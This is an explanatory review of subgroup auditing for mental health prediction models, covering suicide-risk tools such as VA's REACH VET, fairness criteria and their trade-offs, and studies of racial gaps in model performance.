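# Subgroup auditing and equity-drift monitoring for clinical AI in mental health

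## What do prediction models do in mental health care, and what is a subgroup audit?

Prediction models in mental health care estimate how likely a person is to attempt suicide, become aggressive on a ward, return to hospital or drop out of treatment. A subgroup audit is a planned comparison of how such a model performs, and what follows from its use, across groups of patients. Auditors compare groups because a model can work well on average and still make more errors for some of them. They most often compare patients by race and ethnicity, along with sex and age. A performance gap is the difference between two groups on one stated measure. Gaps can widen or close in the years after a model is built, a change called equity drift. Monitoring for it means repeating the audit's comparisons on new patients.

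Kaiser Permanente's *Study examines racial inequity in suicide prediction models* (2021) reported that several of its regions, the insurer and care provider HealthPartners, and the Veterans Health Administration (the health service of the US Department of Veterans Affairs, or VA) had begun using suicide prediction models to guide care. The study it announced was, as far as the researchers knew, the first to test current suicide prediction methods separately in each racial and ethnic group.

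### How a model is built

A prediction model is a formula or algorithm that turns a patient's data into an estimated probability of an outcome, called a risk score. *Complex modeling with detailed temporal predictors* (Shortreed, Walker and colleagues, 2023) describes building such models from 25.8 million mental health visits by 3.1 million people in seven US health systems. For each visit, the researchers assembled predictors, which are facts already in the record: diagnoses, prescriptions, earlier suicide attempts, hospital stays, and answers to a depression questionnaire, which staff had recorded at only about one specialty visit in six. They also gave each visit a label, the recorded outcome that the model has to predict, which here was a suicide attempt, fatal or not, within 90 days. The time window is part of the label, and the researchers built separate models for attempts within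 30 days.

Fitting comes next. The researchers held back about 30% of the specialty visits for testing and fitted their models on the rest. The simplest kind, logistic regression, multiplies each predictor by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a number between 0 and 1:

risk = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …))

The x's are the predictors and the b's are the weights. Fitting means finding the weights that bring the scores closest to the labels. The group also tried random forests (averages over many decision trees) and neural networks, with about 1,500 predictors, and found little improvement over a regression with 100. "AI" in this field can therefore mean a fairly simple model. Government Executive (2025) reported that VA counted its own suicide model, a logistic regression, among the 227 AI uses in its 2024 inventory.

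A risk score affects care only once someone sets a threshold, the score above which the model flags a patient, and decides what staff will do for flagged patients. VA's REACH VET programme is an example. *Evaluating the accuracy of the Veterans Health Administration's REACH VET suicide prediction model* (Harris, Finlay and Meerwijk, 2025) describes the version that VA launched in 2017. Once a month, a regression with 61 variables estimated every patient's risk of dying by suicide in the next 30 days, and the programme flagged the top 0.1%, about 6,300 of 6.3 million people. A coordinator then finds the flagged patients on a dashboard and contacts each patient's clinician, who reviews the care plan and gets in touch with the veteran. McCarthy's *Clinically Based Suicide Prevention* reports that staff attempted outreach to 99% of flagged veterans by September 2021, up from 43% in the programme's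 first months, and that 89% of those attempts succeeded. VA switched to a new algorithm, REACH VET 2.0, in June 2025.

The choice of a 0.1% threshold depends as much on clinicians' workload as on patients' risk. With a lower threshold, a model identifies more of the people in danger but also produces more false alarms, which clinicians may learn to ignore. *Machine Learning Models for Predicting Mental Health Crises in Adolescents*, a systematic review, found no study in its field that had examined how many alerts staff could handle.

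### What is in use and what is still research

Suicide outreach is the main use of prediction models in routine mental health care, and nearly all the examples are American. *Study protocol for a stepped-wedge, randomized controlled trial* describes a trial now under way that tests whether a risk model reduces suicide attempts in the behavioural health clinics of three large health systems. In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises clinicians not to use such models to predict repeat self-harm, and NHS England has repeated the advice. Seyedsalehi, Bailey and colleagues (2025) argue in *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide* that this advice is too sweeping, because the evidence review behind it included only two studies and they found five models that performed well on outside data. Their findings also give sceptics some support, since researchers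 had tested only 14 of the 167 published models on patients from outside the original data.

Staff on psychiatric wards routinely rate patients' risk of violence, but machine-learning models that predict violence, readmission, treatment response or dropout are still largely confined to research. Shipman and Ushakova (2026), in *Fairness-Aware Machine Learning for Predicting Recovery and Dropout in NHS Talking Therapies*, used early-treatment data from England's main programme of psychological therapy. Wang, Vivas-Valencia and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention*, studied medication for opioid use disorder. Software that screens text or speech for signs of illness is also mostly at the research stage, because researchers have usually tested it on old data, as *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Mental Health* found. However,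 VA's inventory lists a tool that searches the clinical notes of veterans in PTSD care for signs of suicidal thinking. Abu-Mahfouz, AlFehaid and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in mental health care*, judge that most models across the field are still proofs of concept.

The most common clinical use of AI in psychiatry is documentation rather than prediction, according to Paulus, Torous and colleagues (2026) in *Responsible and innovative AI for mental health care*. Documentation software listens to an appointment and drafts the note.

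### The basic measures

Suppose a clinic applies a model to 10,000 patients, and 200 of them have the outcome over the following months. The model flagged 590 people, of whom 100 had the outcome.

| | Had the outcome | Did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 100 | 490 | 590 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 9,310 | 9,410 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

The base rate is the share of people who have the outcome (200 of 10,000, or 2%). Sensitivity is the share of people with the outcome whom the model flags (100 of 200, or 50%). Many papers call it the true positive rate, and some report its complement, the false negative rate, the share missed. The false positive rate is the share of people *without* the outcome whom the model flags (490 of 9,800, or 5%). Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flags that are correct (100 of 590, or 16.9%). About five in six flags are wrong despite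 the 5% false positive rate, because that rate applies to 9,800 people, while the 50% sensitivity applies to only 200.

Accuracy, the share of all patients the model classifies correctly, is of little help here. This model's accuracy is 94.1%, but a model that flagged nobody would reach 98%.

Two other measures don't need a threshold. The first, AUC (area under the curve), is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person with the outcome than to a randomly chosen person without it. Random scores give an AUC of about 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUC measures what statisticians call discrimination, which here means how well the model separates people with the outcome from people without it, not unfair treatment. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score would leave it unchanged.

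Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and observed rates. If a model is well calibrated, about 10 in every 100 patients with a score of 10% go on to have the outcome. Halving every score would make that model poorly calibrated. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) recommends that evaluators focus on discrimination, calibration and clinical utility (whether using the model leads to better decisions on average), and warns that poor calibration leads to systematic over- or undertreatment. In suicide research, Seyedsalehi and colleagues found that developers had assessed calibration for only 15 of the 167 models.

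These measures can diverge widely, as they did for the simpler regression that Shortreed and colleagues tested on specialty visits. Its AUC was 0.848, which most readers would consider good. With the threshold set to flag roughly the riskiest 1% of visits, its sensitivity was 16% and its PPV was 10.4%, against a base rate of 0.65%. The average predicted risk among those visits was 14.9% and the observed rate was 10.4%, so the model overstated the risk for the patients on whom staff would act.

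### Supportive and coercive uses

Whether a sensitivity of 50% and a false positive rate of 5% are acceptable depends on what happens to the 590 people.

In a supportive use such as REACH VET, a flag leads to a care review, a call and perhaps a safety plan (a written list of steps to take in a crisis). In VA's evaluation, as McCarthy summarises it, the programme was associated with more completed appointments, more new safety plans, fewer psychiatric admissions and fewer documented suicide attempts, but not with fewer deaths. In the table's terms, 490 people receive attention they did not strictly need, which takes some staff time, and 100 people heading for a crisis receive none. Missing a patient is the worse error here, so sensitivity is the first figure to compare between groups.

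In a coercive use, the flag may lead staff to place a patient they regard as dangerous under constant observation, in seclusion or in physical restraint. The 490 false positives are then the main worry, so the false positive rate and PPV matter most. Missed patients are still a concern, since someone may get hurt, but patients in a group with a higher false positive rate are restricted unnecessarily more often. A study summarised by Psychiatric News (2024) examined this risk in staff ratings of 7,424 acute patients at a Toronto hospital.

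Whether the use of a score is supportive or coercive depends on what staff do in response, not on the model. For example, an aggression score is used supportively when it prompts a nurse to sit down with an agitated patient, but using a suicide score to admit someone involuntarily is coercive. Without a record of what staff did next, an auditor cannot tell which kind of error matters more.

### What is special about psychiatry

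Most psychiatric disorders have no clear biological marker, and diagnosis relies on clinicians' judgement, whereas a cardiologist can check a predicted heart attack against a blood test. Fields, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Governance for anti-racist AI in healthcare*, argue that this makes psychiatric models especially likely to learn racial patterns in how clinicians diagnose rather than actual illness. Paulus and colleagues make the related point that the correct answer rarely exists as a single obvious label and has to be constructed from several sources, with rules for doubtful cases.

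A Dutch mental health institution found this hard even for suicide attempts. *Developing a Suicide Risk Prediction Algorithm Using Electronic Health Record Data* (Hummel, Lorenz-Artz and colleagues, 2026) follows the institution's data scientists as they build a model, which is not yet in clinical use. Two internal sources gave different totals for suicide incidents, partly because the medical director's office kept records of only the severe ones. Clinicians thought the numbers were too low. Staff also had to decide whether a patient who self-harmed had meant to die, and careful people can disagree about that. The team then searched the daily notes for unreported incidents, but the search also matched phrases such as "not feeling suicidal" and template questions about suicidality, which did not record any event. Facility reports can miss deaths too. VA facilities report only about one in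 three suicides among the veterans in their care, and VA relies on national death records for the rest.

The other difficulty is that suicide is rare. Harris and colleagues recomputed REACH VET scores for five months of 2018 and found an average of 179 suicides a month among all patients, of which 3.4 were in the flagged group. The model missed 98.1% of the deaths, and its PPV was 0.054%. Even if every suicide had been in the flagged group, PPV would have been only about 2.8%, because far more patients were flagged than died by suicide. For this reason, developers often predict suicide attempts and deaths together. For that combined outcome, the same scores had a PPV of 5.2% and missed 85.5% of cases.

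### How race and ethnicity get into the record

An audit by race can be no better than the race data in the patient record. Sometimes patients report their own race on a form, sometimes a clerk or nurse enters it based on appearance, name or language, and sometimes nobody fills it in. Databases seldom show which of these happened.

Analysts also choose how to group patients. Shortreed and colleagues counted anyone who reported more than one race or ethnicity in each of those groups, so the groups overlap. About 3% of visits had neither race nor ethnicity recorded. Residual categories are even harder to interpret. *Algorithmic bias in surgical risk prediction models* reviews a surgical example in which the models failed a fairness test only for patients listed as "Other". These patients made up under 6% of the sample, and some may have been misclassified.

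Racial categories are social, and they carry information about how people and institutions have treated someone, but little about biology. Fields and colleagues object to using race as a crude stand-in for experiences that researchers could measure directly, such as stress from racism. They also point out that "Black American" covers both descendants of people enslaved in the United States and families who arrived generations later. Auditors who find a gap between two racial groups therefore still need to explain it, and a group's average can hide large differences within the group.

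Using race as a predictor is separate from using it in an audit. VA removed race and ethnicity from the variables in REACH VET 2.0, according to *Congress Pushes VA to Expand Use of AI to Flag Suicide Risk* (2025). Auditors still need both fields to calculate sensitivity separately for Black and white veterans.

### The four parts of the practice

The first part is the planned subgroup analysis, in which auditors choose the groups, measures and threshold before they see results. Harris and colleagues did something close to this for veterans in contact with the criminal courts, jails or prisons, who made up 0.8% of patients and 11.8% of those flagged. For suicide attempts and deaths together, sensitivity was 28.1% among these veterans and 14.5% among all patients, a performance gap of 13.6 percentage points in the veterans' favour. The researchers could learn very little from the comparison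 for deaths alone, because the group had only 3.4 suicides a month and the plausible range for the share missed was 57% to 97%.

Monitoring over time is the second part, since one audit describes one period and equity drift can make it out of date.

The third is review by the people the model affects, who may notice omissions that performance tables don't show. Women veterans objected that VA's original model overlooked them, and version 2.0 added military sexual trauma and intimate partner violence as risk factors.

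The fourth part, mitigation, is any change meant to reduce a gap or the harm it causes, whether to the data, the model, the threshold or the way staff use the flags. Mitigation requires someone with the power to act on an audit, and Paulus and colleagues want health systems to decide in advance who may pause or modify a model when it becomes less safe.

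## Which differences between groups count as unfair?

When a model performs better for one group than another on some measure, an auditor needs a fairness criterion to judge whether the difference is unfair. A fairness criterion is a rule about which quantity should be equal across groups. Researchers have proposed dozens, many of them in debates about lending and criminal justice, and a model that meets one often fails another. In psychiatry, the choice of criterion also depends on what staff do after the model flags a patient, because a rule that protects patients when staff offer help may harm them when staff use restraint.

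### The main criteria

Five criteria recur in this literature. In the formulas, a and b are two groups of patients, Y is 1 if a patient has the outcome and 0 if not, and S is the risk score.

| Criterion | What must be equal | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Share of patients flagged | P(flag given a) = P(flag given b) |
| Equal opportunity | Sensitivity | P(flag given Y=1, a) = P(flag given Y=1, b) |
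| Equalised odds | Sensitivity and false positive rate | P(flag given Y=y, a) = P(flag given Y=y, b), for y = 1 and y = 0 |
| Equal PPV | Share of flags that are correct | P(Y=1 given flag, a) = P(Y=1 given flag, b) |
| Calibration within groups | Observed rate at each score | P(Y=1 given S=s, a) = P(Y=1 given S=s, b) = s, for every s |

Demographic parity, which requires equal flag rates across groups, is the only one of these criteria that ignores the recorded outcome. This helps when auditors distrust the label. If clinicians have under-recorded suicide attempts in one group, a model can match the records well and still overlook that group, and comparing flag rates may reveal this. But the rule does harm where true risks differ. If one group had twice the other's rate of suicide attempts, an outreach programme that flagged equal shares of both would leave more people in the higher-risk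 group without a call. On a ward, staff could meet the rule by restraining extra low-risk patients from the group with fewer flags. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, objected that the rule permits careful selection in one group and careless selection in the other, as long as the percentages match. They also noted that a perfectly accurate model would violate the rule whenever base rates differ.

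They proposed equal opportunity and equalised odds instead. In their loan example, equal opportunity means that people who would repay have the same chance of getting a loan, whatever their group. In suicide prevention, it would mean that people heading for an attempt have the same chance of being reached. But equal opportunity does not limit false alarms, so a hospital could satisfy it while wrongly restraining far more patients from one group. For coercive uses, where false positives are the main worry, the corresponding requirement is an equal false positive rate across groups.

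Equalised odds requires a model to have the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate in each group. This protects both people who need help and people who need to be left alone. A study of psychiatric patients in Toronto is among those that have used it. However, developers may meet the requirement by making the model worse for the group it served better, which Benitez-Aurioles, Joules and colleagues (2024) call levelling down in *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit*. In an outreach programme, levelling down would mean missing more patients in one group with no gain for the other.

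Equal PPV means a flag is equally likely to be correct in both groups. If a ward restricts the patients a model flags as dangerous, the same share of restricted patients in each group would have been dangerous. PPV does not count the people a model misses, so an outreach programme could reach equal PPV by flagging only the few most obvious cases in one group and leaving the rest without help.

Calibration within groups means that a score corresponds to the same risk in every group, so a clinician who sees "10%" need not adjust it for the patient's race or sex. When calibration fails, one group gets too much or too little care or coercion for its actual risk. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) gives an example from COMPAS, a commercial score that estimates whether a criminal defendant will reoffend. In data from Broward County, Florida, women with a score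 of seven reoffended about as often as men with a score of five. A judge who used the same cutoff for both sexes would have detained some women while releasing men who posed a greater risk.

### Why the criteria conflict

The clinic described earlier had 10,000 patients, 200 of whom had the outcome. Suppose it also serves a second group of 10,000, 400 of whom have the outcome, and the model has the same error rates in both groups.

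| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| People with the outcome | 200 | 400 |
| Correct flags | 100 | 200 |
| False alarms | 490 | 480 |
| Sensitivity | 50% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 5% | 5% |
| PPV | 16.9% | 29.4% |
| Share flagged | 5.9% | 6.8% |

The model satisfies equalised odds exactly, but a flag is much more likely to be correct in the second group. If staff secluded every flagged patient, about 83% of those secluded in the first group would not have had the outcome, compared with 71% in the second.

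Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, set out the identity that ties these numbers together. With p as the base rate:

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × sensitivity

In a group of N people, where a proportion p have the outcome, the number of correct flags is N × p × sensitivity. Multiplying that by (1 − PPV) / PPV gives the number of false alarms, and dividing the false alarms by the N × (1 − p) people without the outcome gives the false positive rate.

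If the clinic wants a PPV of 29.4% in both groups, with sensitivity still at 50%, the identity gives a false positive rate for the first group of 0.0204 × 2.4 × 0.5, or about 2.4%. False alarms in that group would have to fall from 490 to 240 without losing any correct flags. Raising the threshold would not normally achieve this, because it usually removes correct flags too, so the clinic would need better predictions for that group. It could instead equalize PPV by lowering the second group's to 16.9%, but at the same sensitivity this would raise that group's false alarms from 480 to 980 and benefit nobody.

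Chouldechova proved in general that if base rates differ and PPV is equal, sensitivity and the false positive rate cannot both be equal, unless every flag is correct. The proof grew out of a public argument over the COMPAS risk score. ProPublica had found that among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to be rated high-risk. The company behind the score replied that its PPV was about equal for the two groups. Both claims were true. Recorded reoffending was 51% among black defendants and 39% among white defendants, so a score with equal PPV was bound to have unequal error rates.

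Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, reached a similar conclusion about the scores themselves, with no threshold involved. They considered calibration within groups and two balance conditions, which require that people with the outcome have the same average score in each group, and that people without it do too. They proved that a model can meet all three conditions only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. They also proved that a model can come close to meeting all three only if its predictions are close to perfect or the base rates are close to equal.

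Vijaykumar (2020), in *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, worked out when calibrated scores can produce equal error rates at one threshold shared by all groups, and built such scores for COMPAS. This doesn't contradict the earlier theorems, because the PPVs and average scores still differ between groups. Vijaykumar looked for the most accurate score that meets both requirements, which may be less accurate than one built without them.

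The size of the conflict also depends on how far apart the base rates are. If the second group at the clinic had 220 cases rather than 400, its PPV would be 18.4%, and few clinicians would notice the difference. Auditors should therefore report each group's base rate beside its error rates and warn that a recorded base rate may be wrong when the label is flawed.

### Measures that can mislead

AUC is often used to compare subgroups, but calculating it separately within each group doesn't measure how people in one group rank against people in another. For example, a model might give people heading for a crisis a score of 40% in group A and 15% in group B, and give everyone else 20% in group A and 5% in group B. The AUC within each group is 1, because everyone heading for a crisis ranks above everyone who isn't. But everyone in group B who is heading for a crisis ranks below everyone in group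 A who isn't. A programme that works down a single list, as REACH VET does when it flags the top 0.1%, would reach everyone in group A before anyone in group B.

To detect this, Kallus and Zhou (2019), in *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification*, proposed xAUC, the probability that a random case from one group scores above a random non-case from the other. The auditor calculates it in both directions and takes the difference, which in the example is 1 minus 0, the largest possible. When Kallus and Zhou applied xAUC to models of reoffending, income and cardiac arrest, they found disparities that comparisons within groups had not revealed. xAUC has no comparable body of clinical testing, so it is better suited to checking a ranked list than to judging a model.

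Calibrated scores and a single threshold generally don't produce equal error rates across groups, though people often assume they do. Suppose a model gives every patient a score of either 1% or 20%, both scores are accurate in both groups, and staff act on the 20% score. In group C, 1,000 of 10,000 patients have the 20% score, compared with 2,000 of 10,000 in group D.

| | Group C | Group D |
|---|---|---|
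| Cases among high scorers | 200 of 1,000 | 400 of 2,000 |
| Cases among low scorers | 90 of 9,000 | 80 of 8,000 |
| PPV | 20% | 20% |
| Sensitivity | 69% | 83% |
| False positive rate | 8.2% | 16.8% |

Staff treat patients with the same risk in the same way, yet group D's false positive rate is twice as high as group C's. Corbett-Davies and Goel call this the problem of infra-marginality. A threshold policy is even-handed if patients at the margin, whose scores are close to the threshold, face the same standard regardless of group. Error rates average over everyone above or below the threshold, so they also depend on how many people in each group are far from it. Group D does better than group C if a flag leads to outreach and worse if it leads to restraint.

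Calibrated scores don't guarantee equal PPV either, because the average risk among flagged patients can differ between groups. The two-score example avoids this only because every flagged patient has the same score. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) gives a method for getting equal PPV from scores that are calibrated in each group, and proves that if the scores are slightly miscalibrated, the remaining PPV gap is at most twice the largest calibration error. That bound is loose for a rare outcome. An error of two percentage points would allow a PPV gap of four points, and REACH VET's PPV for suicide attempts and deaths together was 5.2%.

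Some clinical papers borrow the four-fifths rule, which began as a screening test in US employment discrimination law. It compares the rates at which two groups receive the favourable decision and raises a concern if the ratio falls outside a band of about 0.80 to 1.25. The rule is a loose form of demographic parity, and a model can pass it even if its error rates differ widely between the groups. *Algorithmic bias in surgical risk prediction models* reviews a study of readmission after bowel cancer surgery in which all four models passed for Black compared with White patients, although AUC and both error rates differed significantly between racial groups.

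The rule is especially weak for coercive uses, where the favourable decision is not being flagged. If a hospital flagged 2% of one group and 10% of another for seclusion, the unflagged shares would be 98% and 90%. Their ratio is 0.92, so the hospital would pass despite flagging one group five times as often. *Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models* (Matos, Van Calster and colleagues, 2026) also points out that meeting the rule is neither necessary nor sufficient under US disparate impact law, the area of law it came from, which covers practices that look neutral but harm a protected group without justification. Official support for this approach is also weakening. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission is close to withdrawing decades-old guidelines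 on avoiding inadvertent discrimination in hiring.

### Comparing benefit rather than error rates

In a review in *The Lancet Digital Health*, Matos and colleagues extracted 63 fairness metrics from 42 papers. Only 19 of the metrics were designed for health care, and only one measures clinical utility. More than half (33) depend on a threshold, which developers often choose without a clinical reason.

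Their ratings are qualitative judgements, which they say need support from simulations and real-world tests. They recommend comparing AUC between groups only alongside a calibration measure. They advise against equalised odds, despite its popularity, mainly because there is no agreed way to combine a sensitivity gap and a false positive gap into one number. An auditor can avoid that problem by reporting the two gaps separately, an approach they accept with caution. They also found that papers rarely gave confidence intervals, even though some groups are very small.

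The utility approach starts from the costs of errors. Corbett-Davies and Goel derive the threshold at which acting and not acting are equally good on average:

t = (b₀₀ + c₁₀) / (b₀₀ + b₁₁ + c₀₁ + c₁₀)

Here b₁₁ and b₀₀ are the benefits of a correct flag and of correctly leaving someone alone, c₁₀ is the cost of a false alarm, and c₀₁ is the cost of a missed case. Because a false alarm costs far less in outreach than in seclusion, t is lower for outreach. Net benefit then measures how well the flags serve a group at that threshold:

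net benefit = (true positives / N) − [t / (1 − t)] × (false positives / N)

When t is 10%, one correct flag is worth nine false alarms, and the clinic's flags have a net benefit equivalent to about 46 correct flags per 10,000 people in the first group and 147 in the second. When t is 20%, one correct flag is worth four false alarms, and the figures become −22.5 and +80. At that threshold, flags that satisfy equalised odds exactly would do net harm in the first group and net good in the second. Net benefit is positive only when PPV is above t, and the first group's PPV is 16.9%. Net benefit could not be negative if the scores were well calibrated and staff acted only on scores of at least 20%. A negative result therefore suggests that the scores overstate that group's risk or that staff are acting on scores below the threshold.

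Ordinary net benefit is a poor basis for comparing one group with another, however. A policy of flagging nobody has a net benefit of zero in every group, although it leaves more people untreated where the outcome is more common. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues therefore add each group's starting position:

subgroup net benefit = (1 − p) + λ × net benefit

The new term λ is how effective the intervention is, from 0 (useless) to 1 (fully effective). If outreach at the clinic halved the risk (λ = 0.5) and t were 10%, the first group would move from 9,800 to 9,823 per 10,000 and the second from 9,600 to 9,673. Both groups gain, and the gap between them narrows from 200 to about 150.

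Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues tested the measure outside psychiatry, on 477,558 people in UK Biobank, a large health research database. They built models to decide who should join a diabetes prevention programme. With no programme, the measure was 9,801 for white participants and 9,380 for Asian participants. A model that used ethnicity as a predictor raised both values and narrowed the gap by 48. Leaving ethnicity out lowered the measure by 32 for Asian participants, because the model then underestimated their risk. Enrolling a random 5% of people also narrowed the gap, by 25, but did so by making both groups worse off.

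Limited capacity makes the choice harder, because giving one patient a place denies it to another. In an example of lung cancer screening with scans for only 3% of people, different ways of allocating the scans changed the total benefit by at most 0.8 per 10,000, but changed the most deprived group's result by 4.2. Suicide outreach programmes could face the same kind of choice, but the effect on total benefit may not be as small.

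A change that narrows the gap in error rates between groups may do little for patients. Anderson, Shaikh and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models*, examined UTICalc, a calculator that helps doctors decide whether to test a feverish young child for a urinary tract infection. Its developers had removed race as a predictor and added two clinical predictors. The gap in sensitivity between Black and other children shrank significantly. Among 112 Black children, the new version added a catheter recommendation for 27 and withdrew one for 7. Average expected utility, a score for the likely results of the decisions, barely changed, falling from 0.9504 to 0.9499.

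Anderson and colleagues conclude that fairness in predictions and fairness in outcomes can diverge, but their evidence is suggestive at best. The utility gap between the groups actually fell by more than half, from 0.0151 to 0.0068, and the change was not statistically significant in a small sample. They also based the utilities on dollar costs, which are a rough guide to how a painful procedure affects a child.

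### Equal error rates, or equal treatment at equal risk?

The case for error-rate criteria is strongest where a flag brings a penalty. Kleinberg and colleagues observe that people without the outcome in the higher-scoring group have done nothing to warrant their higher scores. Chouldechova shows that if every flag brings the same penalty, the difference in average penalty between people without the outcome in two groups is the penalty times the difference in false positive rates. Suppose a ward responded to each flag with eight hours of seclusion. In groups C and D above, patients who would never have become violent would spend on average about 40 minutes longer in seclusion if they belonged to group D, even though the scores were calibrated. Hardt and colleagues add that requiring equal error rates shifts the burden of poor prediction from the badly served group to developers, which gives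 developers a reason to collect better data.

Corbett-Davies and Goel reply that a higher false positive rate is not a reliable sign of poor data. In their analysis of Broward County, black defendants had a much higher false positive rate than white defendants, but the AUC was slightly higher for black defendants (0.76) than for white defendants (0.75). They could equalise the false positive rates by discarding information about black defendants until the AUC fell to 0.57, barely better than chance. The rate can also change without any change in how people are treated. If a hospital began admitting many calm patients from one group, that group's false positive rate would fall, even though staff would restrain the same people as before.

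Those who favour calibration and utility would instead set one threshold according to how harmful each kind of error is, and apply it to the best available estimate of each patient's risk. Patients with the same estimated risk then receive the same treatment, whereas equalising false positive rates can mean treating them differently. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) objects that equalising these rates requires a lower threshold for the group with the lower base rate, regardless of that group's interests. In Broward County, if 25% were the right threshold for detention, equal false positive rates would require 17% for white defendants and 31% for black defendants. White defendants would be detained at too low a risk, and black communities would bear more of the crime committed by released defendants.

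This position has weaknesses, several of which its defenders concede. Even a crude model can easily be calibrated. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a bank that scores applicants only by postcode. If black and white applicants from the same area default equally often, the scores are calibrated, but the bank can still turn away creditworthy black applicants who live in poorer areas. A psychiatric model that relied on neighbourhood and ignored a patient's own history could have the same flaw. Utility calculations also require someone to put a value on an hour of seclusion, and patients may put a very different value on it than the hospital does. The harm may also differ between groups, which Corbett-Davies and Goel accept as a possible reason for group-specific thresholds. The value of λ is often uncertain in mental health, as REACH VET's mixed results show, so an auditor would have to try a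 range of values.

For outreach, the utility approach is more convincing, because equalising error rates by withholding calls helps nobody. For coercion, however, a hospital owes patients in the group with the higher false positive rate an explanation, even if its scores are calibrated. The gap can arise because staff act on lower risks in that group or because the group's recorded rate of violence is higher. Auditors can distinguish these causes by checking calibration in each group and the score at which staff actually intervened. A lower threshold for one group is unequal treatment. If the threshold is the same, the next question is why the records show more violence in that group.

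## Do suicide prediction models work equally well across racial groups?

Some models work equally well across racial groups and others don't, and this can depend on the measure, the threshold and the outcome predicted. Yates Coley and colleagues at Kaiser Permanente raised the question in a 2021 study in *JAMA Psychiatry*. They found that two models for predicting suicide deaths worked well for white, Hispanic and Asian patients but poorly for Black patients, American Indian and Alaska Native patients, and patients with no recorded race. Later studies, most of them about suicide attempts, have found smaller or different gaps.

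### The 2021 study of suicide deaths

Coley's group used records of 13,980,570 outpatient mental health visits by about 1.4 million people in seven US health systems between 2009 and 2017. The outcome was death by suicide within 90 days of a visit. The 768 such deaths followed 3,143 visits, because many people had several visits in their last 90 days. According to Psychiatric News' *Suicide Prediction Models May Lead to Greater Racial Health Disparities* (2021), patients reported their own race and ethnicity, which is more reliable than having staff guess.

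The researchers fitted two models to visits by a random half of the patients and tested them on visits by the other half. The models were a random forest and a logistic regression with LASSO, which shrinks the weights of weak predictors to zero. MDedge, a medical news site, reported that both could take race and ethnicity into account. Coley told Psychiatric News that the team had expected the random forest to be more accurate across races, but it was not.

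The table gives each group's AUC, with 95% confidence intervals (ranges of values compatible with the data) for three of the groups. The second and third columns cover the whole dataset, including the half used for fitting.

| Group | Visits before a suicide | Per 10,000 visits | AUC, regression | AUC, random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 2,134 | 2.65 | 0.828 (0.815–0.840) | 0.812 (0.800–0.826) |
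| Hispanic | 392 | 1.18 | 0.855 | 0.831 |
| Asian | 187 | 2.99 | 0.834 | 0.882 |
| Black | 65 | 0.56 | 0.775 | 0.786 |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 21 | 2.18 | 0.599 (0.513–0.686) | 0.642 (0.579–0.710) |
| Not recorded | 313 | 5.71 | 0.640 (0.598–0.681) | 0.676 (0.638–0.714) |

The gaps in sensitivity were wider. With the threshold at the 90th percentile of risk, the regression flagged 62.2% of the visits that preceded a suicide among white patients (interval 59.2% to 65.0%), 27.5% among patients with no recorded race (21.0% to 34.7%) and 10.0% among Black patients (0% to 23.0%). The random forest flagged 52.8%, 29.3% and 6.7%, respectively. When the researchers flagged only the riskiest 5% of visits, one model identified nearly half of the suicides among white patients and about 7% of those among Black, American Indian and Alaska Native patients, according to Kaiser Permanente. The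 second model's sensitivity was 41% for white patients, 3% for Black patients and 7% for American Indian and Alaska Native patients, MDedge reported.

PPV was bound to be very low in every group, as it was for REACH VET. Even if staff flagged a tenth of each group's visits and the model caught every suicide, PPV would be only 0.27% for white patients and 0.06% for Black patients.

The result for Black patients is based on very few cases. Only 65 of their visits in the whole dataset preceded a suicide, and the researchers tested the models on about half of the dataset. Sensitivities of 10%, 6.7% and 3% would correspond to three, two and one correct flags out of 30 visits. The number of people was probably even smaller, since one person can have several visits. Even so, the top of the interval for Black patients (23%) is far below the bottom of the interval for white patients (59.2%), so chance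 is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

Black patients' recorded suicide rate was about a fifth of the white rate, which may explain part of the gap in sensitivity. The models ranked Black patients fairly well among themselves, with an AUC of 0.775 for the regression, but flagged almost none of those who died. Infra-marginality, described earlier, could produce this gap even if the scores were accurate. The gap is therefore weaker evidence of a faulty model, but the Black patients who died without being flagged would still have received no call.

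The models had trouble ranking people *within* the other two groups, and base rates cannot explain those results. American Indian and Alaska Native patients had a suicide rate close to that of white patients, and patients with no recorded race had a rate more than twice as high. The evidence for American Indian and Alaska Native patients is again thin, with 21 visits in the whole dataset. The finding for patients with no recorded race is much firmer because it rests on 313 visits and has a narrow interval.

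An auditor who dropped records with no race listed before comparing racial groups would have excluded the group with the highest suicide rate. Walter Wilson, who chaired the American Psychiatric Association's council on minority mental health, asked whether these patients distrusted health systems or simply had too few visits for anyone to record their race. The data were not enough to tell. Gregory Simon, one of the researchers, said they also could not tell whether biased care, different use of care or small samples had caused the gaps in model performance.

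### Models that predict attempts

Neither of Coley's models was in clinical use. Kaiser Permanente said that its clinics used models that predict self-harm or suicide attempts, and that an audit of the one used in Washington state had found no racial or ethnic disparities in performance. This is important counter-evidence because that model was guiding care. But the announcement gave no figures, so outsiders cannot tell which measures the auditors compared or how large a gap they could have detected.

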